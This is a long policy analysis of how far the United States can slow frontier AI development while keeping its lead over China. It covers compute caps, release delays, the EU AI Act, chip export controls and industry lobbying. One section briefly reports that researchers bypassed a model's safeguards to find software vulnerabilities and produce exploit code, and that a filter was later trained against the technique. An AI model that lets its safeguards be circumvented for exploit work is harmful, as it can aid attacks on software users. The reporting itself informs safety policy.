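Most AI safety laws would slow development far less than in any of these scenarios. In a 2025 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimated the cost of bills including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mainly require the largest companies to publish a safety policy, test whether their models could help to cause mass casualties, report the results and not retaliate against whistleblowers. He estimated that the testing would cost each company about $25 million, a thousandth or less of the $25 billion to $75 billion that training a model such as GPT-6 would probably cost. People at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. Outside audits and chips that report their location, which he expected safety advocates to request next, might add another 1%.

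A country that could train a model ten times as large as China's best could therefore still train one about 9.8 times as large (10 divided by 1.02). If a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, as he estimates, the extra 2% sets the United States back three to six days.

He considers what would happen if he were wrong by a factor of ten and governments passed ten such laws. Ten laws that each added 10% would multiply the cost by 2.6, which by the same conversion means a delay of five to ten months. That could decide a close race, but nothing in the bills he describes would cause a delay close to that long. Some of their provisions might help protect the lead. SB 53, for example, makes companies disclose how they secure their models' weights, which pressures them to keep Chinese spies out.

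Alexander thinks chip exports matter far more than safety laws. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress in which selling advanced chips to China would shrink the American compute advantage from 10 to 30 times to about two times. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute catches up in six months, and the leader must put a quarter of its compute into research just to stay ahead. A government that sold the chips would therefore give up most of its room to slow down, whatever safety laws it passed.

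Like Abiri's argument about regulation, this calculation does not help the case for pacing, because it covers only rules that barely slow development.

### Limits on research

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project argue for pacing American companies before any agreement with China exists. They think the US government could require this today with almost no preparation and should then try to extend the rules to other countries. They would mostly begin with a pause, then move to either minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research or a ban on using newly trained models for AI research. Under the minimum shares, auditors would not have to decide what counts as safety research, because companies would have to publish nearly everything they did with the safety research share, and a company has little reason to advance its capabilities in public.

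The last and most difficult step would be a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government might allow no more than a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Lifland and colleagues consider this ideal if a government can run it well, because each company could choose how to reduce the danger, for instance by using a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much compute. But estimates of such risks are subjective, so an incompetent or malicious government could misuse them.

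The minimum shares would leave about 5% of compute for research that improves capabilities. That is enough for America to stay ahead if China has a sixteenth of its compute, but slightly too little if China has a ninth. The proposal is therefore close to the point where America would start to lose its lead. Lifland and colleagues propose that the government measure capabilities and adjust the shares over time, so it could raise the 5% if China came too close.

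Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a looser limit. Companies would regularly disclose how they divide their compute, an independent auditor would check the figures, and the companies would then shift compute away from capabilities research. Their example company starts by using 64% of its compute for that research and 19% to serve customers. They estimate that capping the research share at 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI improves itself very rapidly, by about a year. By Gan's square-root rule, going from 64% to 15% would roughly halve a company's research speed. A 15% share is well above the 3% to 6% that the United States would need to stay ahead. But Larsen and Dean think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up a more durable arrangement.

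In the first of two scenarios, ChinaTalk considers limits of this kind and concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead but probably not all of it. One reason is that China depends on American models, which ChinaTalk compares to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream. The other is that each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a company that gives up a large share of its compute falls back less than the size of the cut suggests.

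Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that the American lead in compute is worth several years, while the lead in research is only a few months. A cap on research gives up some of those months but leaves the data centres in place, and companies can use the chips freed from research to serve customers.

The argument is good as long as the compute advantage lasts. It also depends on the country still being able to turn that advantage into a research lead later, which it might not have time to do if its rival reached self-improving AI first.

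### Delays before release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American companies keep developing at full speed but test each new model for longer before releasing it. This would probably preserve the real American lead and might widen it, because Chinese companies would have to wait longer for new models to copy.

Gan's formula shows how that could happen. Suppose the follower from the first example, which is six months behind and depends on the leader for 80% of its progress, learns only from released models. The leader's companies start to hold every model for six months before releasing it. Nothing new comes out during that time, and the follower closes to within about two months of the best public model. Releases then resume with a six-month delay, and the public gap gradually widens to six months again. Development inside the companies has not slowed, so the follower ends up 12 months behind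 the leader's best internal model. If half of what it learns comes from staff, leaks and other channels that do not depend on release, it ends up nine months behind.

The first six months could be politically difficult, since every comparison of public models would show China almost level. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian writes that people in Washington still feel the "DeepSeek shock" and keep thinking China is about to catch up, although repeated tests put it months behind. A government that did not expect the public gap to shrink might abandon the policy before it had time to work.

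ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue from such delays, though not all of it would go to Chinese competitors.

Delaying releases therefore does little to shrink a country's lead. But it doesn't address dangers inside the companies, and it would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. ChinaTalk suggests also limiting research to slow the companies, with delayed releases making up for some of the lost lead.

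### What could make the estimates wrong

Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from diffusion. The 80% figure follows from assuming a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, both of which the AI Futures Project offered as judgments. The same formula gives 94% if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight. If China would catch up with a halted United States in about six months, then diffusion contributes nothing, and the formula cannot rule this out. *America First* proposes measuring the proportion of each foreign release that derives from the public capabilities of American models.

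The estimate that China would lag by roughly 13 months without distillation comes from comparing compute, so it is partly independent of Gan's assumptions, and it supports the idea that diffusion is important. According to ChinaTalk, the true dependence on diffusion is somewhat larger, since distillation is only one way to follow closely. But the compute comparison implies a stronger follower than in Gan's main example, so a catch-up time of eight or nine months seems safer to plan for than 12.

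China's own research could also speed up. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate in both countries. If it grows faster in China, the slowest pace at which the United States can keep its lead rises every month. For now, the United States is trying to slow the growth of China's compute. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said that the company's major releases could go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign compute.

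The Institute for Progress estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to figures cited in Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. If China lost both, it would keep a little over half its present compute, and by Gan's square-root rule its own research would slow by about a quarter. Gan finds that a cut of that size would lengthen the leader's longest possible pause from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen it to 15.2. These gains are useful but small compared with what some companies hope to achieve. Anthropic has argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

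China is unlikely to lose all that compute at once. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find data centres in countries that the US government is not monitoring. Domestic chips are the bigger uncertainty. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Memory is one bottleneck. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun to make a type of fast memory that South Korean companies were shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s, and concedes that fear of China would then be a serious objection to strong safety rules.

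Theft would also make the estimates wrong. Spies do not have to wait for a release, so a theft could erase the extra lead a country gains by holding models back. In Gan's formula, a follower that steals the leader's best model closes the gap in a day. A leader that had paused would lose its lead immediately, because the follower's own research would carry it past. A leader still advancing faster than the follower could on its own would stay ahead, but with no time to spare. Any country that plans to rely on its lead has to protect its models first. In early December 80,000 Hours quoted David Sacks's view that the United States is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts". If that is right, it is a reason to spend money on security as well as to move fast.

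### Slowing down at the wrong moment

Recursive self-improvement could make a few months decisive late in frontier AI development, so it matters when a country slows down as well as by how much.

Gan tests several domestic rules against a follower that keeps racing, again assuming his 18-month takeoff. The follower builds up safety knowledge half as fast as the leader. His main results assume that the danger ends everywhere once either country finishes, perhaps because the winner uses its AI to stop the other's programme. He also calculates the risk if both countries continue to the end. The table gives the leader's shortest catch-up time at any point and the risk that either country causes a catastrophe.

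| Rule in the leading country | Shortest catch-up time | Risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Risk if both continue to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 months | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 0 | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | Loses the lead | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute for research, 25% for safety | 4.5 months | 41% | 86% |
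| 0.85% for research, 25% for safety | 0 | 67% | 67% |
| Only older models may do AI research | 3.9 months | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 1.5 months | 97% | 99% |

The bottom two rules, the ban on using new models for research and the ceiling, increase the total risk in Gan's main case, although both make the leading country's own companies safer. With no rival, the ban would cut the risk from 75% to 68%, and the ceiling would cut it to 65%. Both rules slow the leader most towards the end of the takeoff, when its models are strongest and each month is most dangerous. The follower then nearly catches up, so two very capable programmes run at the same time, one of them with poor safeguards. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to the total risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

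This is a problem for the AI Futures Project, whose ideal rule is a ceiling on risk. It also matters for the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to impose, which is a milder version of the ban. A ceiling that counted the danger from a rival's programme as well as the company's own might fix this, because it would let the leader speed up as the follower approached. If both countries continue to the end, the ban on new models slightly reduces the total risk instead of raising it.

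Limits on compute work better because they spread the delay over the whole takeoff, but a stricter limit isn't always safer. In the main case, leaving 5% of compute for research results in lower risk than leaving 0.85%, because the stricter limit slows the leader so much that a careless follower has years to become dangerous. The stricter limit is safer if both countries continue to the end of the takeoff, because the follower then has more time for its own safety research.

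The last column shows how little one country can achieve alone. If a Chinese programme remains dangerous after an American one has finished, even the best rule in the table leaves a 67% chance of catastrophe. The risk then depends heavily on the follower's safety work. With a 12-month pause, the risk is 94% if the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader, 62% if it learns equally fast, and 47% if it keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's progress. This supports publishing safety research, as Lifland and colleagues would require under their minimum shares. All these figures start from Gan's assumption of a very dangerous takeoff, so the differences between the rules are more informative than the percentages themselves.

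The 12-month pause has the lowest risk in Gan's main case but uses up the entire lead. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), Leicht, a policy researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He is more open to pacing, meaning choosing the speed of development and changing it as security and institutions improve or fall behind. He made the same distinction in an August interview with ChinaTalk, arguing that a pause would not work but a coordinated slowdown might.

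Gan's model partly contradicts Leicht, because in the model a country can regain a lead it has lost. Even if the original leader waits 36 months and the follower overtakes it, the original leader still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6, because it has far more chips and the follower has nobody to copy once it is in front. A follower with as much compute as China seems to have would be harder to catch. In either case, regaining the lead doesn't help a country if its rival can do decisive harm while ahead.

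A long pause also depends on knowing the catch-up time in advance. If a government pauses for 12 months because it trusts Gan's main example, but the true figure is nine, its rival will have been ahead for three months when the pause ends. If the government limits research instead, it can watch the gap narrow and loosen the limit in time, provided it can see what its rival has built.

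## Why national rules struggle with a technology that crosses borders

Estimates of how far a country can slow frontier AI development assume that its companies obey the limit. Whether they do depends partly on what the rule controls. Some rules apply where a company develops a model, some where it sells the model, and some restrict who may obtain chips or models. Companies and users get around each kind differently.

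### How each kind of rule leaks

A development rule limits training or research, for example by capping research compute. If the cap applies only to data centres at home, a company can avoid it by renting chips abroad and doing its research there. If the cap covers every company with headquarters in the country, wherever it trains, the company also has to move its headquarters to avoid it. Neither version covers foreign companies that train abroad.

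A market rule sets conditions for selling or using models in a country, whoever developed them, so it can cover foreign companies. It does not bind a company that sells only elsewhere, or that keeps its best model for its own research. Open-weight models are also hard to control this way, because once people have downloaded one, they can run it with no seller for the regulator to fine, and nobody can recall the copies.

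An access rule limits who may obtain chips or models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips to a forbidden buyer, but a permitted buyer in a third country may resell the chips or rent out their computing time over the internet. If it rents out computing time, the chips never enter the forbidden country. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off foreign customers within hours, but those customers may find a similar model elsewhere.

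Slowing frontier AI development depends mainly on development rules, because only these directly slow research inside companies. Market and access rules can support them by making it expensive for companies to leave or by slowing rivals.

### Regulatory arbitrage and the Brussels effect

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold treat AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. Within one country, the government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government either tolerates it or enforces harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. A company that finds this enforcement too burdensome can leave the market. Companies tend to comply when evasion would be more burdensome than compliance, or when they fear that evasion would bring stricter rules later.

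Governments also compete for investment. A government with looser rules may attract companies from stricter countries, which is called regulatory arbitrage, and the stricter governments then come under pressure to loosen their own rules. *AI regulation* (2025), by Lancieri and his co-authors, describes Trump's order of January 2025, which revoked several of the previous administration's safety measures, as an invitation to such arbitrage. A government can resist by insisting that companies follow its rules everywhere, but if many governments do so, companies face conflicting demands and may have to build a separate product for each market. The article therefore describes a trade-off between arbitrage and fragmentation.

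The "Brussels effect" is the opposite of arbitrage. A large market adopts a strict rule, and companies follow it worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than several. Apple, for example, changed its chargers to USB-C everywhere after the European Union required it. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the market must be large, the rule strict and the regulator competent, and companies must find it hard to leave and expensive to make separate versions. The law can also spread if other governments copy it.

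These conditions suit some rules better than others. Suppose a company earns $2 billion a year in Europe and much more elsewhere. If Europe requires safety tests that cost $25 million per model, the company runs them once and sells the same tested model everywhere. If Europe requires a six-month wait before each release, the company delays only its European release, since separate release dates cost it almost nothing. If Europe admits only companies that halve the speed of their research worldwide, the company cannot comply for Europe alone, so the rule would take effect elsewhere too if the company obeyed. But the company might then fall behind its competitors, so it would probably give up the $2 billion instead.

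The Brussels effect therefore works best for rules that cost companies little to follow, while a slowdown would cost them a lot by design. Several large markets acting together could still make leaving too expensive, even for a company that expected to win the AI race.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, mainly regulates the market for AI. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. None of these duties limits how fast a company may improve its models.

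The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains that such thresholds are attractive because large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so regulators can identify the few companies that carry them out and leave everyone else alone. But he warns that the thresholds become less useful if companies improve their models by other means, such as letting a model reason for longer when it answers. Distillation could also make them less useful, because a student model needs less training. The European Commission can also designate a model directly, but it first has to know that the model deserves attention.

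In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It mainly changed the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Many of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The reasons stated in the law are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act demands too much, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU has only given itself more time (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026).

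The postponement did not cover general-purpose models. The Commission has had the power to fine their providers since 2 August 2026. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office can now carry out inspections, demand information and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover while an infringement continues. So the delays weaken the Act's limits on how Europeans use AI, but they are little evidence of whether Europe could regulate frontier AI.

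The evidence for a Brussels effect is weak so far. Lancieri and his co-authors note that Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching some of their newest AI in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. The company in the invented case responds to a waiting period in the same way. The US federal government moved in the opposite direction from the EU. The safety frameworks that the EU expects from frontier companies resemble what California requires, but leading companies had begun to publish similar policies in 2023, so both governments may have borrowed from the industry. A large fine, or an order to withdraw a model that a company badly wanted to sell, would be a proper test of the effect.

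Lancieri and his co-authors predict "strategic fragmentation", in which governments insist on independence over matters such as computing infrastructure and cooperate where it benefits them. They expect neither a Brussels effect nor worldwide harmonisation soon. Separate markets help slow AI development by raising companies' costs and hindering the spread of new methods, but governments that value independence are less likely to accept a common limit on the pace of development.

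### State laws in the United States

If safety laws drove AI companies away, this should happen first among American states, because a company can leave California for Texas without changing its currency, its chip supplier or most of its customers. But California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give companies little reason to move, since Alexander estimates that such laws add very little to the cost of training a frontier model. The two laws also overlap, so a company can probably use much of the same work to comply with both.

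If a state passed a law that would halve the speed of research, a company could move its researchers to a neighbouring state and continue almost as before, unless the first state could keep the company's products off its market. The same would be true of a cap that depended on where the data centre was.

The federal government threatens existing state laws more than relocation does. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) counts about 370 AI measures introduced in state legislatures in 2026. He also reports that a presidential order of December 2025 sought to override state AI regulation, and that in March 2026 the administration urged Congress to set a uniform national standard. Such a standard would stop companies from exploiting differences between state laws, but a weak one would also prevent states from imposing stricter rules.

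### The case against regulating development

Steven Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution who once ran science policy at the US Department of Energy, makes the broadest argument that frontier AI development is hard to regulate. He accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI within their borders. But he argues that no country can decide alone what capabilities exist in the world, and that worldwide regulation would fail for three reasons.

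Koonin first argues that AI development is harder to verify than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs large plants and rare materials that inspectors can find. AI training and weather forecasting use similar data centres, and he says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on a rented cluster looks no different from running a forecast. The training methods are public, and he says a determined developer needs only "a credit card and a cloud account". A finished model can be sent across the world in seconds.

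National self-interest adds to the problem, he argues, because countries keep agreements only when doing so requires little sacrifice, and leading in AI brings both military and economic power. An agreement would mainly hold back the more trustworthy countries, since democracies would comply in public view while authoritarian governments could cheat in secret.

Koonin's last reason is that limits on AI would require doctors, farmers and teachers to give up better tools, whereas a ban on nuclear weapons requires most countries to give up only a weapon. He doubts that any government could resist the demand for those tools for long.

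He applies the same reasoning to a proposal to supervise AI companies the way banks are supervised. A bank can't escape its supervisor because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI company that found supervision intolerable could, he says, "relocate, distribute, or open-source". He therefore wants American companies to keep confidential records of capabilities, tests and incidents for a government body, but opposes rules that slow Western development without slowing others equally. He also recommends better defences, narrow international agreements on uses such as biological weapons, and continued American leadership in frontier AI.

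### What is hard to move

Koonin's argument fits small models better than frontier ones, which take more than a credit card to build. GLM-5.5, the next flagship model from the Chinese company Zhipu, has roughly 3 trillion parameters, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. That is more than 40 times as many as in Koonin's example. Zhipu's rival Moonshot has money and already rents chips abroad, but a person who knows its operations said that China could not supply enough computing power to replace those chips.

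The chips are scarce because very few companies can make them. 80,000 Hours points out that only ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019. It puts American production of AI computing power at about 50 times China's. The limited supply of chips is the kind of physical bottleneck that Koonin says AI lacks.

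A frontier company in the United States would also struggle to leave. It would need new data centres and electricity abroad, and Amazon, one of the largest providers of rented compute, expects to be short of capacity this year and next. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* notes that Europe lacks large data centres and power generation. Existing contracts would also make leaving harder, since Anthropic alone has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and servers. A company could move its legal headquarters in weeks, but its research would stay where its chips were until it had built or rented data centres elsewhere.

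The United States could use its control over chip exports to keep AI companies under supervision. Since November 2026, its export rules have required a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, but they exempt companies with headquarters in the United States. An American company that moved its headquarters to Singapore to avoid a research cap would lose that exemption. The rule has a different purpose and does not impose the same licence requirement on shipments to Germany or France, but Congress could attach similar conditions to a pacing law.

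Koonin's own advice is also in tension with the idea that anyone with a cloud account could build a frontier model. He wants the United States to stay at the frontier and secure its supply chains, but if anyone could build such a model, the country would have no lead to keep and no reason to secure those supply chains.

Part of his argument still holds. Finished models are easy to copy, and the compute needed to match an existing model keeps falling, so a rule for large data centres can delay a capability's first appearance more easily than its later spread. Counting chips also doesn't reveal what they are used for. An auditor inside the company can distinguish research from serving customers, but a foreign government can't do so from a satellite picture. Most importantly, American control over chips and capital gives Washington much less power over Chinese companies that use Chinese chips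 than over American companies.

### Chip export controls before November 2026

The American controls on chips for China are the longest-running test of an access rule for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs them for the Commerce Department, issued the first broad set in October 2022. Its aim was to keep China from using advanced chips and supercomputers to modernise its armed forces, not to slow AI in general.

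The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since kept closing gaps in its export controls. In October 2023 it changed how it measures chips, extended its controls to less powerful ones, and required licences for exports to more countries through which goods might reach China (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). In December 2024 it added a package of controls meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips itself (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls*, 2024). US rules issued that month also banned sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need.

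A month later, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which tried to manage the spread of AI worldwide. It divided countries into three groups. Close allies could import chips freely, most other countries faced annual limits, and rivals such as China could get almost none. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of advanced closed models. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

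Chinese companies still obtained American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027. Some purchases are legal. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards, normally used for games and design, that fall just under the export limits. They could also have bought the more powerful H200, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect Chinese chipmakers.

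Smugglers supply other buyers. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and smuggled, or tried to smuggle, at least $160 million worth. Enforcement can reduce this trade. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. However, buyers may have found other routes that this figure doesn't cover.

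Renting computing time abroad became the largest channel for Chinese companies to use advanced chips. The 2023 rule forbade exports of these chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not explicitly cover a foreign data centre that kept the chips and sold their computing time. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became leading importers of AI chips. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a contract with the American company Oracle.

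In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. Each carried a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model there and fly home with it, so no chips would cross the Chinese border for an export inspector to see.

### The rule on rented compute

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the rule, set out in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Data centres that already provide this computing power have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission.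 BIS decides applications case by case.

"Large" means more than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the limit applies to the combined computing power that restricted companies receive at one data centre, or at several that share work "as a unified whole". A Chinese company could therefore still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites, if no other restricted company used those sites. It could use the chips to serve customers or run small experiments, but it would need a licence to connect the sites for one big training run.

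The rule also makes it harder for chip suppliers to avoid asking questions, because BIS presumes that a supplier knew of a violation if the data centre cannot or will not show that it complies. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so ByteDance could keep renting chips to rank videos. The new licences for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil target smuggling and apply however the buyer intends to use the chips.

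The legal basis is weaker than the text suggests. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing time was not an export. It also supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. National Law Review reports that BIS now claims renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. A data centre operator that relied on the earlier advice would have good reason to challenge that claim.

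Suppliers reacted quickly. The Business Times cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. Data centres in the region now have spare computing power, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*. Moonshot has been looking for chips in Europe, but the rule covers European data centres too.

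The reported effects on models are still mostly forecasts. One person familiar with Moonshot's work told Reuters that its next flagship, Kimi K4, might be delayed until mid-2027. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Zhipu attributed part of that delay to American companies' defences against distillation. The rule can explain little of the delay, because it took effect in late November, after the delay had begun. These accounts come from unnamed people who spoke within days of the change, before any data centre had reached the licence deadline.

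Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term. Losing rented chips should hurt pretraining most, while reduced distillation affects later stages of training, so its effects appear sooner. Over time, however, Chan thinks switching to domestic hardware could make Chinese AI less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Zhipu and DeepSeek are already working with Huawei. Huawei's next AI chip will perform 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin when running models, so replacing the American chips will take many more Chinese ones.

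Export controls have contributed to America's large advantage in compute, which gives it room to slow down, but they do not slow American companies. They also show how long a government can take to fix a rule. Chinese companies rented chips through the gap in the 2023 rule for three years, twice as long as the takeoff in Gan's model. If AI began to improve itself that quickly, a pacing rule with a similar gap might fail before anyone fixed it.

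### The restriction on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and a less restricted version, Mythos 5, to a few partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, whether in the United States or abroad, from accessing either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company switched both models off for everyone because it could not immediately check users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

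The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, the order did not keep this ability from foreigners, who could get it from a Chinese company. Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding, though government testers also judged Fable 5's safeguards to be very strong.

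Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM 5.2 on 13 June. It cannot have built the model in response, but the timing helped its sales pitch. Its co-founder Tang Jie criticised AI systems that were "subject to revocation at any moment". Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5 scored about 17% higher than GLM 5.2 at the time, on average across a set of tests. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes Chinese models as an alternative supply that American export controls cannot reach.

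Europeans were alarmed, but disagreed about whether to invest in their own models or secure access to American ones by contract. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* predicted little economic harm in the short run, because OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 was still available and open-weight models were only months behind. The same substitutes would limit what any country could achieve by withholding one company's model. Restricting all American frontier models would have a larger effect, but it would give foreign customers a stronger reason to support other suppliers.

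The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 returned at first only for approved American organisations. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An executive order earlier in June had set up voluntary government testing for up to 30 days before release.

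Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported in July that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. According to it-daily's *Between outrage and political pressure*, the June order relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, which had not been repealed although the government had said it would not enforce the rule. The November rule on rented chips removed that control, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. If it-daily is right, the government would need another legal basis to repeat the order, even though it has tightened controls on the chips that companies use to build such models.

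## How industry influence shapes limits on AI development

The companies a pacing rule would slow down can try to influence how it is written, long before it takes effect and they have a chance to evade it.

### The theory of regulatory capture

In his classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries often welcome regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do alone, such as fix prices or keep out new competitors. In a standard example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated US airlines, did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years, according to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026).

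An industry can win favourable rules because a few companies share the gains while millions of people share the costs. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to three companies and costs 100 million households $15 each. The country loses a net $500 million. But each company gains about $333 million, which justifies spending millions on lobbyists, while hardly any household would spend a day fighting over $15.

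Regulators also depend on the industry for information. AI companies know best what their unreleased models can do, how long a safety test takes and what a delay would cost. An official who hears mainly from them may come to see the problem as they do, even if nobody offers a bribe or a job.

A slowdown would divide costs and benefits just as unevenly. A handful of companies could lose billions of dollars, while everyone would share the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe. The theory therefore predicts that limits on AI will usually be too weak, and that companies unable to prevent a limit will try to shift most of the cost to their rivals. Wealthy donors can partly correct the imbalance by funding campaigns on the public's behalf. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has spent more than $1 billion on AI safety advocacy, according to Townhall, but he was also an early investor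 in Anthropic.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A bad law that companies had no part in is not capture, and neither is a good law that they asked for. Capture is hard to prove because people disagree about what the public interest is. The experts in the study named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

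### How companies reach policymakers

In January and February 2024, Wei and his co-authors held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of these experts were in the United States, with others in Britain and the European Union. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers showed them a list of channels through which an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which experts named each channel as important, and covers only the channels for which the article discusses a count.

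| Channel | What companies do | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet policymakers privately or at events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers or give them access to compute | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from deference to famous or technically skilled executives | 7 |
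| Media capture | Pay for articles and events, or cultivate journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Support politicians with money or favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of bodies that set standards | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Companies can set the agenda without lobbying against a law. When a company publishes its own safety policy, legislators may use it as their first draft and overlook alternatives that the company never considered. Some of the experts thought Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had this effect. Companies can also move a discussion from political choices to technical details, which they know better than anyone else. A former congressional staffer compared this to arguing with the military about strategy using the military's own statistics.

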